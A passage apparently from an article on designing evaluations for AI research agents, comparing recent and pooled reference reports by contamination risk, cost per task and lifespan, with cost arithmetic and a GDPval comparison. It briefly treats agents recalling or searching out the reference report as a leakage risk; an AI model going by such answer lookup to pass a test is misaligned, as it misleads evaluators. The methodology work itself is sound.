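| Recent | Recall only | Low per report, but every edition needs new references and reruns of older agents | Months, until a model with a later cutoff appears | Good: the reference is public |
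| Pooled | Neither, but one report earns less | About ten or more comparable reports per type | Potentially years, because the requirements name no company or date | Good if the builder can share the source reports |

A builder can combine a recent reference with a filtered search tool to keep the agent from either remembering or finding the report, though only until the next training cutoff. A pool of private reports would last longer, and its cost per task depends on how often the builder can reuse it. Ten commissioned reports at $1,800 each cost $18,000 for one type of report. If the rubric drawn from them served for 50 firms, that would be $360 per task, about what GDPval estimates for a single piece of professional work. The saving depends on whether the requirements suit firms outside the pool, which Wang and colleagues say they have not established.
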